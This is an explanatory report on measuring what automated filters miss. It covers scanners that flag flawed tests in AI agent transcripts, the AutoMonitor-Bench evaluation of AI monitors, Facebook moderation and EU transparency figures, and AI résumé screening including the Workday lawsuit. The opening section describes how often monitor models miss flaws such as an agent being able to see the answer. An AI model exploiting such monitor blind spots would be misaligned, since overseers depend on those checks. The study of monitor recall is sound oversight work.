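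| Flaw in the test | Scanner model | Raw count | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can see the answer | GPT-5.4 | 84% | 70% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 42% |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 25% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 45% |
| Answer is easy to guess | GPT-5.4 | 95% | 93% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 44% |
| Broken tools | GPT-5.4 | 90% | 74% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 17% |

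In the third row, GPT-5.4 caught an estimated 25% of the flaws after weighting, with a 95% interval of 13% to 51%. It caught 14 of the 20 confirmed flaws, but the six it missed came from much larger groups of unflagged transcripts, so each represented many others. The raw figures rank GPT-5.4 above Claude Sonnet 4.6 at finding this flaw, but the weighted estimates reverse that order.

Mohl and colleagues calculated that they needed about 100 confirmed flaws for a usable estimate of recall. If 10% of transcripts have a flaw, finding that many in a random sample means reading about 1,000 transcripts. Even with their more efficient design, they had only 10 to 62 confirmed flaws of each type. The people checking the transcripts could also see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

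In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided the shortage of positives by building 1,505 pairs of good and bad responses. They tested 22 models as monitors and found that those with fewer misses generally raised more false alarms. Training a small model on known kinds of misbehaviour helped it detect similar cases but didn't reliably help with new kinds.

### Four misses among 29 unflagged messages

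Reading even a few discards can reveal a serious problem. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) searched 777,453 chatbot conversations for hostile or coercive user messages. It flagged any message picked out by either a list of word patterns or an existing moderation model, which came to 4.96% of the roughly 1.5 million that users sent.

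One of the researchers then read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found that four of them (13.8%) should have been flagged. If that rate held for all unflagged messages, the detectors would have missed about 196,000, and recall would be about 27% even if every flagged message was correct. The paper's 95% interval for the 13.8% rate runs from 5.5% to 30.6%, and even at 5.5%, recall would still be below 50%.

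The true uncertainty is wider than that interval because the 29 messages weren't a simple random sample. They were the first in a set of 300, and all came from one part of the dataset. Three of the four misses involved templates, which users often copy, and similar messages may have been grouped together. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the clustering and call for a larger check with a second annotator. Labelling the other 271 messages would be an easy start.

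## Content moderation

A harmful post that a filter clears usually stays public, so any user who sees it can report it. These reports give large platforms more outside evidence about misses than most operators of AI filters have. The platforms also publish many figures about their moderation, but few measure misses.

### The path of a post

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of software that check what users upload. Rate limits stop accounts that post too fast. Matching software looks for copies of material that Meta has already banned. AI models estimate how likely a post is to break a rule, and can then remove it, show it to fewer people (which Meta calls demotion), send it to a human reviewer, or do nothing.

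In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and similar items in the EU, 81% of them automatically. The automated share depended heavily on the type of violation. It was 99% for spam but only 11% for violence and incitement.

Moderators can miss a harmful post if the model scores it as harmless, or if it ranks too low in the review queue for anyone to reach. A demoted post that no moderator sees is also a miss, although it reaches fewer people.

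User reports recover some of these misses. In the same six months, users sent Facebook about 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content, and 19% of them led to a removal or restriction. Notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that national regulators have approved for their expertise, led to a removal 79% of the time, but there were only 401 of them. These figures exclude another 339 trusted flagger notices that Meta couldn't assign to either Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to any action.

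If Meta leaves a reported post up, the person who reported it can ask for another review. Facebook received 1.94 million such requests about ordinary posts and removed 190,252 items as a result. Each of those items had got past both the filter and the first review.

The number of reports also depends on how hard it is to file one. In November 2026 Meta settled an EU case by agreeing to let users report illegal content in two clicks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). The EU's technology chief said reporting had taken up to 20 clicks (CNA, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier*).

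### The proactive rate and Facebook's 2021 estimates

The proactive rate is the share of removed content that the platform found before any user reported it. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts. The platform's software finds 48 of them, users report another two, and the platform removes all 50. Its proactive rate is 96%, but it has removed only 5% of the hateful posts.

Easier reporting can lower the proactive rate even when the platform removes more hate speech than before. If users report 12 posts instead of two, the platform removes 60 posts and its proactive rate falls to 80%.

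Facebook's own figures for 2021 showed a gap of this kind. Daily Maverick reports that the company said its AI had detected 96.7% of the hate speech it acted on in the first three months of the year. But in March, an internal team estimated that automated systems were removing posts that accounted for only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech, according to Gizmodo Australia. The estimate for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement was 0.6%. Both estimates come from documents that former employee Frances Haugen took from the company.

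The figures have different definitions:

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 96.7% (published) | Hate speech that AI detected | Hate speech that Facebook acted on |
| 3–5% (internal) | Views of hate speech in posts that software removed | All views of hate speech |
| 0.05% (published) | Views of hate speech | All views of content |

Press accounts often confused these definitions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) wrote that Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that Facebook "removes 94 percent of the hate speech it finds", which isn't what a proactive rate measures.

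Facebook objected that the internal estimate was too narrow. ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* reports that, according to a Facebook spokesman, the percentages covered only posts AI had removed and left out other measures such as demotion. The objection is fair, because a post that software found and a person then removed counted towards the 96.7% but not towards the 3–5%. The share of hate speech that Facebook removed by all methods could therefore have been well above 5%. It was probably still low, since one employee wrote that getting the number beyond 10% to 20% would be "very difficult" without a major change in strategy.

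Rosen (2021), Facebook's head of integrity, conceded the main criticism of the proactive rate in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, writing that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Platforms still publish the rate. According to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026), Meta says it proactively detected more than 97% of the 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content it acted on in the first half of 2026.

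### Prevalence

Rosen argued that people should judge Facebook by prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. The company estimates this share by labelling a sample of views. Unlike the proactive rate, prevalence depends on what the filter missed. The published figure for hate speech was 0.05% of views, and it had fallen by almost half in nine months.

A low prevalence, like a low elusion rate, doesn't imply high recall. A global average can also hide a serious local problem. If one language made up 1% of all views, and 2% of the views in that language were of hate speech, they would add only 0.02 percentage points to the global prevalence.

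Wei and colleagues suspect that large platforms combine prevalence with removal counts to calculate recall internally. Outsiders generally can't do this, because Meta publishes removals as a count of items and prevalence as a share of views.

Estimates of prevalence also change when reviewers label the sample differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes higher prevalence of nudity, graphic violence and bullying largely to better training and new procedures for reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives a similar explanation for an earlier rise in graphic violence. If better training makes reviewers find more violations, the earlier estimates were probably too low.

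Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, announced that AI would help to measure prevalence from the next report onwards. The next report, *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), shows that the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. The models may well have caused the fall, but if similar models both filter posts and label the sample, their shared blind spots would also lower the measured prevalence.

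### Reversed decisions

Facebook users appealed 2.25 million removals of posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, and the company restored 786,034 items. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversed moderation decisions across all platforms in two years. Independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*.

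These numbers are mostly about wrongful removals, so a platform that removed nothing would have a perfect record.

Until recently, Meta's main indicator of accuracy in its EU reports was the automation overturn rate, the share of automatic removals that it later reversed. The rate for Facebook and Instagram together was 4.1%. For Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. All 24 languages were above the overall rate, presumably because that rate also covers things like fake accounts, whose owners seldom appeal. Meta acknowledges that some errors are never reversed and that some reversals don't correct an error.

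### Harmful content that got through

**Scam advertisements.** In December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) reports that millions of these ads had drawn billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated images of public figures to promote fake investments. Meta reviews ads mainly with automated tools, so most of these ads had presumably passed automated review. The Commission found the problem through a formal investigation it opened in April 2024. It also says that users who recognised scam ads lacked adequate tools to report them. Meta can still contest the finding.

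Meta says it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. This is another proactive rate, and it doesn't rule out millions of scam ads getting through, especially if they were difficult to report.

In *Post in Polish Targeting Trans People* (2024), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a Facebook post that used a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag to encourage trans people to kill themselves. Eleven users reported the post a total of 12 times. Meta's automated system sent two of the reports to human reviewers, who left the post up, and closed the other ten, discarding reports that should have corrected its error. Meta removed the post only after a user appealed to the Board and the Board took up the case.

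**The Christchurch attack.** In March 2019, a gunman used Facebook to livestream his attack on a mosque in New Zealand. Facebook said its AI hadn't detected the video, partly because it had been trained on too few similar ones. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video after the police contacted the company.

**Assamese and Burmese.** Facebook's AI couldn't detect hate speech in Assamese, a major language of north-east India, according to The Federal's *Unmasking of Facebook; letting problematic content slip past its radar*. Staff and outside researchers had raised this before the 2021 elections in the state of Assam, and the public learned of it from Haugen's documents. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reports that political groups in India and Myanmar used Facebook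 to incite violence, and that much of this got through because too few moderators spoke the local languages. Such a shortage also makes missed posts harder to find, since labeling training data and auditing samples require people who can read the language.

The campaign group Global Witness tested this in 2022 with planted cases. It submitted eight ads in Burmese that called for violence against the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar. Facebook approved all eight, and the group withdrew them before anyone could see them. A filter that caught even half of such ads would be very unlikely to approve all eight.

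### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. The largest platforms must also break these figures down by official EU language. The law doesn't define accuracy, so for the first few years each company chose its own measure. TikTok (2025), for example, reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025.

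The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common reporting template. Platforms now have to report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system. They also have to publish a measure of users' exposure to illegal or rule-breaking content, such as its share of all views, and count complaints about decisions to leave reported content up. They can report a separate miss rate, but it would add no information if recall is calculated properly.

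The template calls for these measures "for automatically removed content". That makes sense for precision, but recall calculated only on removed items is always 100%. The regulation requires companies to describe their method but doesn't specify how they should look for misses.

The first reports in the new format covered the second half of 2025 and came out by the end of February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the common format makes it easier to compare platforms. It does make the number of moderation decisions easier to compare, but it helps much less with comparing recall.

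### Do the published recall figures include misses?

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight platforms. Most report almost perfect results, but the three measures together reveal something about the data behind them. If A is accuracy, P precision and R recall, and all three come from the same set of items, then the share of violating items in that set is

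v = (1 − A) / ((1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P)

The top of the fraction is the filter's overall error rate, and the bottom is the number of errors, both misses and false alarms, per violating item. The last column of this table shows the formula's results for the published figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
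| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

It is implausible that 96% of TikTok posts break the rules, so the company must have calculated its figures on a set made up almost entirely of violations. Social Media Today reports TikTok's statement that automated systems dealt with 93.8% of all violating content without human review, which is exactly the recall TikTok published. Its "recall" therefore seems to be the share of the violations it found that software handled alone, which leaves out any violation that nobody found.

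Pinterest and X also seem to have used sets that consisted mostly of violations. Recall measured on such a set is valid only if its violations are a random sample of all violations on the platform. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items, because a filter with 94% precision and 95% recall has an accuracy of at least 89%.

Facebook and Instagram have two of the lowest recall figures, but probably among the most informative. The implied share of violations is low enough to fit an ordinary sample of posts, so the figures plausibly include violations the systems missed. If so, Facebook's automated systems failed to catch about half of the violating content in the EU. This isn't comparable with the 3–5% from 2021, which covered only hate speech and counted views.

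YouTube's recall figure for user content is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it means the software caught about one violation in 670, but the company may have used an unusual definition of recall. The software's accuracy is still 98.9%, because violations are rare.

The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven and Pinterest none. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, which can hide poor results for a minority language.

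The DSA's public database can't fill these gaps. The eight platforms sent it 630 million records for the same six months, but each record describes an action that a platform took, so posts that the platforms left alone don't appear in it.

### Fewer wrongful removals or fewer misses?

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech, focus automated scanning on illegal content and serious violations, and generally wait for a user report before acting on less serious ones. This makes user reports the main way of finding many kinds of violation, but they miss material that nobody wants to report, such as a hateful post in a group whose members all agree with it.

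Meta argues that it had been removing too much legitimate content. It estimates that about one in ten removals in the third quarter of 2025 was a mistake. The mistakes made up less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but Facebook and Instagram users post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so even a rate of 0.05% would mean at least 50 million wrongful removals. Rosen argued in 2021 that a low threshold for removing hate speech would also harm people who describe their experience of it or condemn it. According to MPR News, journalists and activists in Gaza and Syria complained that Facebook had flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content.

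Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company has cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. But a company can also make fewer mistakes by removing less content. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's study of the DSA reports, *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, cites a finding that Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. If the same share of removals were wrong as before, a cut of that size would reduce mistakes by 74%.

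Critics say that this has exposed users to more abuse. Social Media Today argues that Meta is letting through content that its systems could detect. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta, however, reports that prevalence has stayed about the same for most types of violation. Both could be right, because Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, and comments that the new rules allow don't count towards prevalence, even if the campaign group considers them hateful.

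A better filter could reduce both kinds of error. Meta says newer AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If both looked at the same content, the human teams missed at least half of the solicitation.

Meta now publishes its worldwide precision, which was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the company measures this by having people label samples of content it has acted on. Meta doesn't publish worldwide recall, so readers can see whether wrongful removals are becoming rarer but not how many more violations Meta is leaving up in exchange. The closest substitute is Facebook's recall in the EU, most recently 52%, which would show the trend if Meta kept the definition and the rules the same from one report to the next.

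## Résumé screening

Evidence about the applicants whom hiring filters discard is scarce because nobody outside an employer can see an application that no recruiter opened, whereas users can report a harmful post that a platform left up. Most of the evidence shows who gets rejected, not who should have been accepted.

### How applicants go unread without an automatic rejection

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and manage job applications. One optional feature, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and each application and compares them. The employer then sees "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

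Workday told Fortune (2025) that its AI tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. That can be true even if most applications go unread. Suppose 2,404 people apply for a job. A recruiter sorts them by match, opens the top 100 and fills the job without opening the other 2,304. The software rejected nobody, but when the recruiter closes the vacancy, everyone who wasn't hired gets the same rejection email.

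A log of who rejected each applicant wouldn't reveal this, because it would list the recruiter's name 2,304 times. To audit its filter, an employer has to record whether anyone opened each file. The "unable to score" group deserves a separate check, because a recruiter who starts with the strong matches may never get to it, even though the label doesn't indicate anything about an applicant's ability.

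Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing a discrimination case against Workday, wrote in an order that a "low" label could count as a denied recommendation even if the software can't reject anyone by itself. She left the two sides to work out whether "good" and "fair" count too, which in effect means agreeing on which applicants count as discarded.

Recruiters sometimes shortlist low-ranked applicants. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, cite research in which people with fewer applications to handle shortlisted 18% to 31% of the applicants ranked in the bottom half. But the jobs in their own study averaged 2,404 applications each, too many for anyone to read them all.

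### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues studied data from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games instead of résumés. Between December 2018 and December 2022, about 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications through it, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company gave the researchers the data voluntarily and could ask them to remove only confidential information.

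Applicants screened by pymetrics play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, it recommends 58.2% of the applicants for a position.

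The model therefore gives higher scores to applicants who play like the current staff. A capable applicant who plays differently could get a low score. If the employer then hires only high scorers, later versions of the model may never learn from anyone like that applicant.

The researchers checked the recommendations for adverse impact using a test from US employment law. A screening tool fails the test if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, pymetrics passes. It recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

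US guidance applies the test to each job separately, though, and pooling can hide a problem. In this invented example, job A fails clearly but the total looks fine:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job B | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.91 |

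Bommasani and colleagues tested each position and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data. Those 82 positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. They found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 47 of 883 positions, which received 14.74% of applications from Asian applicants.

These counts are probably too low. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 members of a group had done so. They also used a stricter threshold because they were testing so many positions at once. Without it, 17.6% of positions would show adverse impact against Black applicants instead of 10.6%.

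If the models had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected group in the positions with adverse impact, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed. The study did not measure how good any applicant was, so some of these 40,833 rejections may have been correct. The total also leaves out every qualified applicant whom a model rejected at a position without adverse impact.

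### Rejected everywhere

The study also followed people who applied for several jobs. Of the 35,712 people who sent four applications, 10%, or roughly 3,600, got no recommendation at all. Of the 522 who sent exactly ten, 4%, or about 21, got none, but this result is based on much less data.

Both rates are higher than chance would produce. If 41.8% of applicants were rejected independently for each position, about 3% of people would be rejected for all four and 0.02% for all ten. Bommasani and colleagues also found a clear excess in a more careful comparison that used each position's own rejection rate.

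This is partly because applicants can play the games only once every 330 days, so one bad session counts against them in every application for almost a year. Also, 42 of the models served more than one employer. Someone who applied to two employers that shared a model could get the same score twice while believing that each company had considered the application separately.

Some people are weaker candidates for most jobs, so employers who judged applicants accurately and independently would often reject the same people. Finding more shared rejections than expected by chance therefore doesn't prove that the models were wrong.

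Bommasani and colleagues argue that the pattern is distinctive of shared algorithms, because they found no such excess in the fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters sent to 108 large employers. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons real applicants get the same answer everywhere.

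### Rerunning the algorithms

Because pymetrics' models always return the same score for the same input and the company had stored applicants' game results, researchers could find out how a model would have scored someone who never applied for the job. This can't be done with a human recruiter. The researchers picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked the company to run their game results through 495 models. They got scores for only 939 of the applicants because the company's systems had changed.

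Every one of the 939 would have got a recommendation somewhere. The least successful applicant got one from 52 models, or 11%.

Since nobody applies for every job, the researchers also ran a more realistic test. For each applicant, they took the models that had assessed that person and added every model that shared an applicant with any of them. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then simulated applications by drawing models at random from each person's set. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

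An employer could use the same method in an audit by running its rejected applications through a model built for a similar job and having recruiters read those on which the two models disagree. This would be an easy second way to find errors, but the second model would use the same input as the filter and probably make many of the same mistakes.

Rerunning a model shows only what the model decided. If 52 models recommend an applicant and 443 don't, the 443 rejections could be right for those jobs, or many of them could be wrong. The study measures patterns of rejection, not whether the rejected applicants would have done well. Finding that out requires interviewing or hiring them, so *Hiring as Exploration* had to rely on applicants who got interviews.

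Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to résumé screening either. But Kim and colleagues found that language models made strongly correlated errors when rating résumés, so different résumé filters could still reject the same applicants repeatedly.

### The second form at Google DeepMind

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on the risks of advanced AI, had warned job applicants about the company's hiring system. In a document for applicants, the team said there was a "non-trivial probability" that the system would wrongly reject their CV or pass it on too late. It offered them a second form that would guarantee that someone on the team read their CV. The Star reprinted the report as *Google's AI team tells job seekers its HR filters are unreliable*.

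A spokesperson denied that the company's systems wrongly filter out applicants, and said the form let résumés "go past the recruiter review". Bloomberg describes the risk as automatic screening by AI, but the sentence it quotes from the document mentions only "an applications system". The team may have been worried about software, recruiters, delays or all of these.

The warning is good evidence that the team distrusts the normal process, since a team that believed it worked would have little reason to give itself extra reading. But we can't infer a miss rate from the warning, because the team doesn't see the people the system holds back. Two or three strong candidates who turned up later by another route could have prompted it. Even a system with 99% recall would miss that many out of several hundred suitable applicants.

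Bloomberg's report doesn't identify any applicant whom the system wrongly rejected. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Google DeepMind Safety Team Bypasses Unreliable AI Hiring Filters*, nevertheless classifies the case as realised harm.

The team could use its form to measure recall. Suppose 200 people use both routes, and the team judges 40 of them worth interviewing without knowing what the normal process decided. If the normal process passed 30 of those 40, its recall for this group would be 75%, with a 95% interval of about 59% to 87%. This requires the company to let the normal process finish in each case. People who find the form may also be better connected than other applicants, so the figure might not apply to everyone.

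### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, in some cases within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and no court has decided whether they do.

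In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss a claim that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as a proxy for disability (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). An employer could test for that directly with pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the gap. In July she turned down Workday's request for an early appeal on the age claim (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

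The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age group, so that its members would have to sue individually. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

The case has shown that useful records exist. Workday told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it can see which customers turned on AI features and, if the customer consents, look up an applicant's match score. It also estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform since September 2020. That number includes applications that people read and turned down, so it doesn't show how many the filters discarded.

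Getting the records is much harder. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday doesn't have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because it doesn't control that data. Under Workday's contracts, the customers own it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs had demanded the data from customers, some of whom told them to ask Workday (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

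The same ruling keeps Workday's own bias tests secret. Attorney-client privilege applies because Workday's lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman and colleagues therefore advise other companies to run their bias tests under lawyers' direction. A company that checked its discarded applicants in the same way might find hundreds of misses and never have to disclose them.

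Workday now argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. These are one side's arguments, but they show how little the plaintiffs have been able to see after more than three years.

Workday also argues that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features as from the nearly 500 that hadn't. This tells us little about misses, because most applicants are rejected with or without a filter, and their accounts can't show whether the filter changed who was rejected. According to Columbus' BIN 1230, the plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications.

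The plaintiffs could win without anyone identifying any misses. Their main claim is that the software puts certain groups at a disadvantage. Judge Lin explained that applicants who want the court to stop a discriminatory practice don't have to prove they were qualified, although their qualifications could affect any damages. So the court could decide the main claim without anyone judging a sample of rejected applications.

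Such a sample would be feasible if the plaintiffs obtained the files. Qualified people are far more common among rejected applicants than real attacks are among closed security alerts, so a few hundred labels per type of job would be informative. The two sides would probably disagree about who was qualified, as recruiters do with one another.

### Would the law find a wrongly rejected applicant?

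New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates or scores between sexes and between racial groups. The audit wouldn't detect that the filter had rejected a qualified applicant, because the law doesn't require anyone to check whether rejected applicants were qualified.

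A useless filter can pass an audit that only compares selection rates between men and women. Suppose 300 qualified men and 300 qualified women apply, along with many unqualified people of both sexes, and the software picks 20% of each sex at random. The selection rates are equal, so the audit finds no disparity, but the software has rejected about 480 of the 600 qualified applicants.

The law is also a weak check on discrimination. The city's guidance appears to let auditors pool data from many employers, which Bommasani and colleagues warn can hide disparities at particular jobs. They also cite research showing that employers have discretion over whether the law covers them. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

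The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers have to state how accurate their systems are, and employers have to keep logs and assign people to oversee the software. A provider could meet the accuracy requirement by measuring recall on a sample of rejected applicants, which would reveal qualified people the software rejected, but the Act doesn't require that measure. An overseer who looks only at the shortlist won't find these errors.

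The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Explanations could expose individual mistakes, but, as with appeals, applicants have to suspect an error and ask.

Bommasani and colleagues give the original Act's start date for these duties, August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for uses such as hiring to as late as December 2, 2027, so anyone relying on the original date should check whether the delay has taken effect.

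Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep, for at least four years, the data that automated hiring systems use and produce. The regulations don't require anyone to look for qualified applicants whom the system rejected. But a court or regulator that obtained the files could have recruiters judge a random sample of the rejected applications, even years after the employer had filled the job.
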